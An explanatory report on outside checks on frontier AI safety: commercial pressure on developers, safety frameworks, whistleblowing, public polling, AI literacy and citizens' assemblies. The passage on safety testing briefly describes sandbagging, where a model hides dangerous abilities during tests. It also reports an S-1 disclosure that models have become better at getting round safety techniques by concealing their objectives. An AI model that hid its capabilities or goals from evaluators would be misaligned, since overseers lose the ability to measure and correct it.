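# Public oversight of AI safety: citizen knowledge, professional standards and whistleblower protection

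## How commercial pressure limits outside checks on AI safety

Public oversight of AI safety means the checks that outsiders can place on AI companies, where outsiders are people who neither own nor run them. They include citizens, professional bodies, legislators and regulators, as well as employees who tell these groups what is happening inside. They have four main tools: informed public engagement, demands for a safety review before a model is released, professional standards for the people who build it, and legal protection for workers who report danger. Finance and engineering have used versions of these tools for decades. AI is hard to oversee because the companies know far more about their models than anyone else does and stand to lose a great deal of money by being slow.

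### The companies and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed models from eight such companies as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Most of the financial detail that has come out since then concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

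Before releasing a model, a developer runs safety tests on it. In a dangerous-capability test, staff set the model tasks that would matter to someone planning harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or fixing a failed step in growing a pathogen. They compare its score with a threshold the company set beforehand, and a high score is the bad result. Other tests check the model's conduct, such as whether it deceives the people running it. A fail is usually stronger evidence than a pass, because testers may not have found the prompt that brings the ability out, and a capable model might hide it ("sandbagging"). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic had warned investors of a similar problem. The company said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and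 that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

Developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A system card is released with a model and describes what the company tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy on how the company will handle catastrophic risks from models it has not built yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats if-then pairs as the core of a good framework. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a stated strength in place. If it cannot, it stops developing or releasing the model until it can.

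The company writes both documents and chooses what goes into them. Outsiders can read them, try the released model and, if the company is publicly traded, read its securities filings. They normally cannot see raw test results, tests the company ran but left out, or any meeting where managers weighed a bad result against a launch date. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where information is scarce. A few companies have recently let outside assessors work inside them, on varying terms.

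Outsiders find it even harder to judge models that a company has not released, because a system card normally comes out with the release. In November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Some staff also accused management of putting the race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. These were anonymous fears rather than test results, and readers could not check them. But the public heard about these models from journalists because no published document covered them.

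### What a slow release costs

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes pay in shares, which cost another $2.6 billion that quarter, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

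Anthropic is in better shape than OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million. Dina cautions that the two companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic books the full sale when a cloud partner sells access to Claude, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand out of $141 billion raised. The pressure on Anthropic comes from its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, or nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, wrote that AI companies keep going back to investors because their revenue, though huge, has not kept pace with spending.

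Rivals' releases concentrate this pressure on particular dates. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only about 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a decline in the relative quality of Anthropic's models, at a time when people disliked several Claude versions and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Over the same two quarters, OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50% because of new models and steep price cuts. A single swing is weak evidence, and Mowshowitz notes claims that the season also held sales back, but it suggests that customers can switch within a quarter. A manager who wants another month of testing while a competitor releases a model therefore has to expect the delay to hurt the next quarter's results.

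Staff feel the same pressure through their shares. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, put the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so the typical holding is probably nearer $10 million than $44 million. That is still enough to change how a person thinks about a bad test result. Cameron counts about 1.8 billion employee stock options and 1.1 billion other share awards, so each dollar off the share price reduces staff wealth by roughly $2.9 billion, or half a million dollars per employee on average.

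Staff also cannot sell all their stock right away and then speak freely. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. They must hold the rest, more than half, for longer.

OpenAI has no listed shares, but its staff have been selling their equity for some time. In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that employees of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion. In August, OpenAI bought back $7 billion of shares from its staff at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026). These sales point to a problem with the definition of public oversight, because the insiders it relies on usually own part of the company. Confidentiality agreements also discourage them from speaking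 out, as current and former employees of AI companies complained in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

### Why markets and promises may not be enough

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a relationship knows something important that the other side cannot find out. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article from about 2019, applied the idea to AI and the public, focusing on discrimination. In one example, the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that employers had used a Facebook tool to show job advertisements only to men. The people who lost out were hard to identify because, as their lawyer put it, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Trade secrecy also kept outsiders from inspecting the software. Katyal concluded that protecting whistleblowers could offset some of that secrecy at a time when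 legislators seemed reluctant to act.

Even if customers knew exactly how dangerous a frontier model was, many would buy it anyway, because most of the harm from, say, an engineered pathogen would fall on people who never bought the model. Better information for buyers does not solve this problem, so somebody has to act for the people who are not party to the sale.

Companies have tried to fill the gap with promises, chiefly in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The commitments were often vague. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", without saying who had the final decision. Several measured their own risk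 against that of competitors, which would let safety standards fall across the whole industry. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear reason. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, and their practice may be better or worse. Caution about an immature science can explain only part of the shortfall, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. Where the law does impose a penalty, it is small compared with the sums above. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

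A commitment that depends only on a company's own restraint can also give way when money is short, as OpenAI's position on advertising shows, although nobody's safety depended on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once described advertising in ChatGPT as a "last resort". The company began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

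### The companies' reply

AI companies argue, with some merit, that they already have strong reasons to be careful because a disaster would ruin their reputation, bring lawsuits and drive customers away. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, and a bank or drug company that spends on that scale can take its business elsewhere. Share ownership also gives employees a reason to be careful, since a delayed release would only reduce the value of their shares, while a catastrophe traced to Claude would wipe it out. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which AI companies often responded to public scoring, particularly where their reputation affected hiring or their dealings with regulators.

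Both companies also say that they have built restraint into their structure. In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Dina (2026) reports Altman as saying that a nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after it lists its shares, that the mission will come before the share price, and that the company is ready to grow more slowly than it could. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

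Companies' conduct matters more than their structure, and there is some evidence of good conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. This is probably the best single piece of evidence on the companies' side, but it doesn't show outsiders how many models with similar results were released.

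Liability, reputation and customers all give AI developers commercial reasons to prevent harm, but liability is the weakest of the three. A company can lose at most what it is worth. If a model contributed to $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay only 15% of it before going bankrupt, so a developer deciding on purely financial grounds whether to release the model would ignore the other 85%. Insurance does not solve this problem. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry. Reputation and customer pressure work only once people find out about a harm, and customers mostly notice whether a product is useful to them. All three pressures should work tolerably well on harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace, but they are poorly suited to a rare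 disaster that only the developer's own staff could have foreseen.

### Four checks and the steps they share

Any outside check depends on the same four steps: someone learns of a danger, a person with power over the company hears of it, that person acts, and the company responds because the law, its customers or its own board would make it hard not to.

An outside check on AI safety can fail even after a powerful institution learns of a danger and acts. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with officials approving access customer by customer over security concerns. But this was a request, and whether a company must comply with a request depends on what the government can do if it refuses.

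An outside check works only if every step succeeds, so the steps' probabilities multiply. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fourth succeeds 20% of the time, the check works about 15% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Making one of the strong steps perfect raises that to 16%, while doubling the weak step's success rate raises it to 29%. Real steps are not fully independent, since a report from a credible engineer is more likely both to be heard and to be acted on. Even so, a designer has reason to find the weakest step before working on any other.

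| Check | Who has to learn of the danger | Who has to act | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed public engagement | Citizens | Legislators, who answer to voters | Public worry is wide but vague, and officials can ignore it |
| Pre-deployment review | Reviewers with access to the unreleased model | A regulator or the company's board | Reviewers see only what the company shows them, or have no power to delay a release |
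| Professional standards | Engineers and their professional body | The professional body or the employer | Nobody needs a licence to build a model, so the body has little to take away |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee | The official who receives the report | The employee stays silent, or the danger breaks no law that the official enforces |

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer is reviewing test results for a model due for release in ten days. The model's score on a dangerous-capability test is above the threshold at which the company's own framework calls for stronger safeguards than the model has. The engineer tells the managers in charge, and they decide to release the model anyway. They may have plausible reasons, such as doubts about whether the test measures anything real, but they also know that a rival is about to launch.

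Here the engineer knows of the danger, but the managers, the only people with power who also know, have chosen to go ahead. Nobody outside the company knows. The engineer has signed a confidentiality agreement, holds shares that are mostly still locked up, and cannot be certain that the managers are wrong. An outsider who receives a report has at most ten days to understand the result, decide whether to believe it and get the company to stop.

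## Measuring and improving what the public knows about AI safety

Citizens cannot inspect unreleased AI models, so they influence AI companies mostly through legislators who want their votes. Legislators and campaigners who hope to use that influence need to find out what the public knows about AI safety, what it wants done and how much it cares. These three often do not go together. A voter can want strict rules for AI without knowing how a chatbot works, and can hold that view for years without it ever affecting how they vote.

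### Knowing, wanting and caring

To find out what people know, a pollster has to ask questions with right answers. To find out what they want, the pollster should make them choose between policies after telling them the drawbacks of each. To find out what they care about, it is best to ask which issues matter most before mentioning AI, because mentioning it brings it to mind.

Many surveys measure how much people have heard about AI instead of testing what they know. Pew Research Center found in *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) that the share of US adults who say they have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research instead asked 2,301 American adults factual questions in August 2025, and Mishra (2026) reanalysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?* Of those surveyed, 86% knew that chatbots write text,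 but only 28% knew that a chatbot produces its answer by predicting which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks the answer up in a database. About half (51%) knew that an AI "hallucination" means the system has made something up.

People who used chatbots regularly did no better. Only 27% of them knew about next-word prediction, and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%). So people do not seem to learn much about AI by using it.

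These questions also cover only a small part of what citizens need to know for oversight. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still believe that a government agency has to approve each new model, which is not true in the United States. The outside safety assessments that President Trump and AI executives agreed on in late September 2026 were voluntary and took the place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A survey built for oversight would include questions about who tests a model before release and what happens to a company whose model fails. Campaigners could use the answers to decide whether to explain the danger or the gap in the law.

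### American opinion before and after the September warnings

Americans were uneasy about AI well before insiders began warning about it in September 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who are more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

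In September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, and several pollsters surveyed the public over the following weeks. Quinnipiac University provides the most direct comparison because it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports the March result, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports the September one.

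The best figures on public opinion about the pace of AI development come from two panels that recruit members at random. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported Pew's February survey, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey centre. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked support for regulation.

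| Answer | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55%, March 2026 (Bloomberg) | 53%, September 24–27, 1,202 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI is developing too quickly | 63%, February 2026, 5,119 adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | 64%, September 24–28, 2,140 adults (Labow) |
| I want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 (Navigator Research) | 66%, October 2026 (Navigator Research) |

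The warnings seem to have changed these general attitudes very little. Quinnipiac's two-point fall is well within sampling error. The figures on pace are hard to compare because they come from different pollsters, and 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas nearly everybody in the AP-NORC poll picked "too quickly", "too slowly" or "about right". Navigator's six-point rise is real, but it covers ten months and may have begun long before September. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had already risen from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

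The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. Repeating those questions would be a better test because it could separate the effect of September from the longer trend. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

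The September polls do show that many people now accept that AI could be catastrophic. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted September 13–15, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

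But when Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. A campaign only about runaway AI therefore addresses the greater concern of about a third of the public.

Opinion is also starting to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Support for regulation has remained more bipartisan, and Navigator found that 61% of Republicans want more regulation. Campaigners have reason to keep that support from becoming partisan.

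British views on regulation look similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a survey of about 3,500 people in March 2025. About 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

### How wording inflates support

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) is unusually useful because it asked the same 1,007 likely voters about very similar policies in different ways on June 10 and 11, 2026. Some 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. Both proposals would stop developers until somebody shows that the next step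 is safe, yet support for them differs by 61 points.

Most of that gap comes from the alternative respondents were offered. When the institute set the ban against no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards.

The other 19 points are the difference between asking people whether they agree with a statement and asking them to choose between two policies. Some of this is probably acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that the effect is around 10%. The rest may reflect a real difference between the proposals, since a ban on anything "more powerful than today's" would apply much sooner than a ban on AI "smarter than humans".

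A campaigner could truthfully report 82%, 63% or 21% from this one survey. A company lobbyist could do the same.

Support for binding rules in general is more stable. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and 65% preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review. The institute focuses on the risks of advanced AI and drew its sample from people who sign up to take online surveys. Both are reasons to treat its exact percentages with care, but neither would explain a 42-point swing among the same respondents.

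Other surveys show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question includes a drawback, which is good practice, but offers no rival policy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 question that did offer one, in which 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. Adding a rival policy explains only part of the 27-point difference, because "strict regulation" is also a bigger demand than "independent standards".

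Answers to questions about extinction are even less reliable. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About seven months later, Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely. Many people probably have no settled view on the matter and form one when a pollster asks, since it seems unlikely that half of those who were worried changed their minds while AI was getting steadily more capable.

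Academic surveys use agree-or-disagree items too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation". Researchers can still use such an item to compare groups that are equally prone to agreeing, but it doesn't reliably measure how many people want a rule. Anyone commissioning a poll can show how much the wording matters by giving each of two versions to a random half of the sample and publishing both results.

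### Why wide support can carry little weight

The same poll by Jain's magazine, *The Argument*, asked voters for their two most important issues, and just 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about two in 27 of the people who expect AI to end humanity, or 7%, treat it as a top issue. That is hardly more than among voters in general, which suggests that believing in the danger has almost no effect on what people vote about.

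Political scientists use "salience" to mean the importance voters attach to an issue. A legislator can safely ignore a preference with low salience because few people will change their vote over it. A determined minority can then beat a large majority, and the 8% who want no regulation include people with a great deal of money at stake.

AI has probably become more salient to voters since June. Claims Journal described it as a key issue in the midterm elections, largely because of job losses and the effect of data centres on electricity prices. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. But these voters are angry about their bills and jobs. A politician could satisfy them by moving a data centre or capping electricity prices, which would not help the engineer with the failed safety test.

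### What AI literacy covers

Campaigners and governments often respond to findings like Mishra's by proposing to teach people about AI. The most common starting point is *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) by the computing researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko. They define AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, work with it effectively and use it as a tool. They list 17 of them under five questions:

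- What is AI?
- What can AI do?
- How does AI work?
- How should AI be used?
- How do people perceive AI?

Most of the competencies on the list concern the technology, such as recognising when a product uses AI or understanding that a system learns from data. The question "How should AI be used?" has only one competency, ethics, which means being able to describe different views on issues such as privacy, bias and accountability. People would need more than that to judge a developer's claim that its model is safe.

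The OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025. It groups 22 competences into four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The first domain includes deciding whether to accept an AI system's output. The framework also expects pupils to weigh AI's benefits against its risks to society. The framework matters because the OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, and governments tend to teach what PISA measures.

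Both lists treat the pupil mainly as a user. An overseer needs some different knowledge, which even someone who writes excellent prompts may lack. For example, a test question might describe a company that reports its new model scored below the danger threshold, and ask what the reader would want to know next. Good answers include whether anyone outside the company saw the raw results and how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the dangerous ability.

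### Self-ratings and test scores

A course can raise people's confidence without improving their knowledge, so it matters how researchers measure AI literacy. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced a scored test called AICOS, notes that many existing scales ask people to rate themselves. It cites studies in which self-rated and tested knowledge were weakly correlated or uncorrelated. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that the two kinds of measure are misaligned.

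If the correlation is close to zero, an employer or a ministry can't use a self-rating scale to find out who needs teaching. The scale will also miss people who are confidently wrong. For example, the 45% in Mishra's study who believe chatbots look up answers in a database probably wouldn't describe themselves as confused.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants played the part of a language model going through training, while a control group did something else. Afterwards the 141 people in the treatment group rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, and the 133 controls rated theirs at 51.4. The difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is respectable for one short exercise, but it is a difference in how literate people felt, so it doesn't show that they knew more. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, so the role-play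 itself had little to do with the drop. The control material also discussed AI's limitations, which may explain why trust fell in that group too.

### What literacy does to people

Tests with right answers give firmer evidence. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static material on four topics, including fairness and how language models work. People who used the simulations improved their overall scores on three topics. The static material helped too, and which version worked better depended on the topic. The study's participants were mostly under 40, and their most common qualification was a bachelor's degree, so they may have been easier to teach than the general public.

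*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people against political persuasion by a chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned people to see the warning or not, and everyone then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. In one study, a third group also learned the chatbot's specific motives. The finding has some bearing on oversight because citizens may ask a chatbot about the rules for the company that made it. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

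The best-known result is that people with lower AI literacy are typically more receptive to using AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this in cross-country data and six further studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In four surveys, people had expected the opposite. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical, which made them more receptive to it. Beliefs about AI's capability, ethics or feared effect on humanity did not explain the link.

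This gives AI companies an incentive not to teach customers how AI works, because doing so could leave them with fewer customers. *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (American Marketing Association, 2025) points out that emphasising the "magic" of AI can encourage adoption but may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

### What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty for companies in February 2025, when Article 4 of its AI Act took effect. The article covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them at work. It originally required both to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

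The European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU AI Act in November 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council of member governments then wanted a purely voluntary provision on AI literacy, and the European Parliament wanted a more prescriptive one. Under the final compromise, providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others who act on their behalf, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The change came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

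Under Article 4 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses AI to read scans must do something to train its radiologists, but it need not show that every one of them could spot a bad reading, and nobody has to teach the patients. A frontier developer that sells its models in Europe must support AI literacy among its own employees, though they probably need it least. Article 4 may well make workplaces safer, but it does little for public oversight because the duty covers only people who work for the company or on its behalf.

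The softer wording also makes it easier for an employer to comply by offering a course that teaches staff to use AI but not to judge when to rely on it. Employers gain much more from staff who work faster with AI than from staff who question whether to use it. An hour on writing prompts is inexpensive and popular, and it looks like a measure to support literacy. A regulator who wanted more could ask whether the course included cases where staff should reject the system's output.

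### Does more knowledge produce more oversight?

Supporters of AI education tend to assume that informed citizens will demand stronger checks on AI companies. This depends on three steps, each supported by weaker evidence than the one before: knowledge has to make people more sceptical, scepticism has to lead them to support a specific rule, and that support has to change how they vote or act.

Tully and colleagues' finding supports the first step, at least for people as consumers. Gallup also found that familiarity with AI rose in every age group while views of it became more negative. Views worsened most among adults under 30, 47% of whom said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. But many other things changed that year, including the job market for graduates. Pew's figures are evidence against the first step. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans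 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 48%, while the share more concerned than excited stayed at 52%.

Support for regulation seems to depend more on fear and trust than on knowledge. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled how such attitudes are related and estimated that a person who thinks EU rules on AI are not strict enough has a 60% chance of strongly agreeing that AI is uncontrollable, compared with 29% for someone who finds the rules appropriate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) linked support for slowing or banning advanced AI to perceived risk and to trust in government. These are correlations, and people who already want regulation may exaggerate the danger to justify it.

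Teaching could reduce support. A system that predicts text well enough can also write working code for an attack, but someone who learns in a single lesson that a chatbot predicts the next word may easily conclude that it is only a fancy autocomplete and can't hurt anybody. Voting is the weakest step because, judging by Jain's figures, convincing more people of the danger may not win many votes.

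The better argument for teaching the public about AI safety is that it makes their demands harder to evade. Quinnipiac found that 91% of Americans think it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, but a company can meet that demand with almost anything, including a promise. Voters who understand the difference between voluntary and required assessments can ask for required ones and notice when they get only voluntary ones. A few thousand well-informed journalists, legislative staff and local campaigners might be enough to achieve this, without the whole public taking a course. A citizens' assembly also gives a small group the time to learn properly.

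### Who pays for the lessons

Much of the money for AI education comes from AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would fund a $23 million training academy intended to reach 400,000 teachers over five years. Code.org, a nonprofit that technology companies have long funded, supported the OECD and Commission framework.

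Schools have good reasons to accept company funding. The companies have the expertise and the tools, and few education budgets have a spare $23 million. Even if the funders dictate nothing, the content will suit them, because a course built around their products will spend its time on how to use those products. Tully and colleagues' results suggest that a course in critical judgment could leave its sponsor with fewer customers. This is an argument from incentives, which researchers could test by comparing how graduates of sponsored and independent courses score on the same objective test. In the meantime, a school can accept the money on condition that teachers control the syllabus and that the course covers failures of the sponsor's models.

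### Relying on experts

A sceptic might say that this teaching is unnecessary. Citizens are busy, and frontier AI is hard even for specialists, so it would be more sensible to find trustworthy experts and defer to them, just as passengers who don't understand turbines trust the people who certify the planes. Americans seem to like the idea, since Navigator found that they most trust independent experts, outside both government and the AI industry, to regulate AI.

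This is largely right, and nobody should expect citizens to evaluate a dangerous-capability test themselves. But the passenger relies on a certification system with legal powers and decades of crash statistics. AI has no equivalent, and the public distrusts most of those who might run one. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Citizens would have to press for an independent body before they could defer to it.

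Citizens also have to choose between experts who disagree. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice deciding which of two experts to trust could look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The last two work badly for AI safety. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. The people with the best access to unreleased models usually hold shares in the company developing them, while independent experts often haven't seen the evidence.

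Citizens who rely on experts still need some knowledge of their own, though much less than a machine learning course would teach. Before accepting an assurance that a model is safe, they should ask who paid the expert, whether the expert saw the raw results, and whether the company could have blocked an unfavorable report. Teaching this would take an afternoon, and pollsters could use right-or-wrong questions to check whether people had learned it.

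## Running a citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly gives a few dozen ordinary people more time to study AI than most voters have. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. They pay and brief the members, then ask them for recommendations. A deliberative poll is larger and usually shorter. Organisers ask several hundred people the same survey questions before and after they discuss an issue, and the main result is the change in their answers. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) calls both "deliberative mini-publics" and notes that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made them a permanent part of city government.

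### Setting the question and getting a promise

The sponsor, usually a government or a company, starts by choosing the question. Members can judge how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, or who should make the final decision on a release, but they can't evaluate a dangerous-capability test. A workable question might be, "When a model scores above its developer's danger threshold, who should decide whether the company may release it?"

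An assembly's question can also be too narrow for its members. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), one member complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of data centres' environmental impact. The organisers replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. A few members wrote environmental proposals on their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

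This problem is harder when the sponsor is a company. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered 38 proposals, on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human or let users form romantic relationships with them. These were reasonable proposals to put to the public, but none concerned whether Meta should release a model that fails a safety test. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which guards against slanted information but not against the omission of questions.

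One remedy is to let citizens set the agenda. In German-speaking Belgium, a permanent council of citizens has chosen the topics for assemblies since 2019. A more modest California bill, AB 2103 of 2026, would bar outside funders from choosing the topics of the state's public deliberations.

Before invitations go out, the sponsor should also promise in writing to answer each recommendation by a set date. In Snohomish, the county council was expected to say which proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*. A promise like this leaves the council free to reject recommendations but makes it embarrassing to ignore them.

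### Drawing 40 members from 10,000 invitations

Suppose organisers post 10,000 invitations in a region where 35% of adults have a degree, and 400 people volunteer for 40 seats. Graduates are more willing to take part, so they make up 60% of the volunteers. A simple lottery would pass that imbalance on to the assembly. With quotas, organisers fix the number of seats for each group in advance and draw names within each group.

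| Group | Share of adults | Volunteers | Expected seats, simple lottery | Seats with a quota | Each volunteer's chance with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 35% | 240 | 24 | 14 | 5.8% |
| No degree | 65% | 160 | 16 | 26 | 16.3% |

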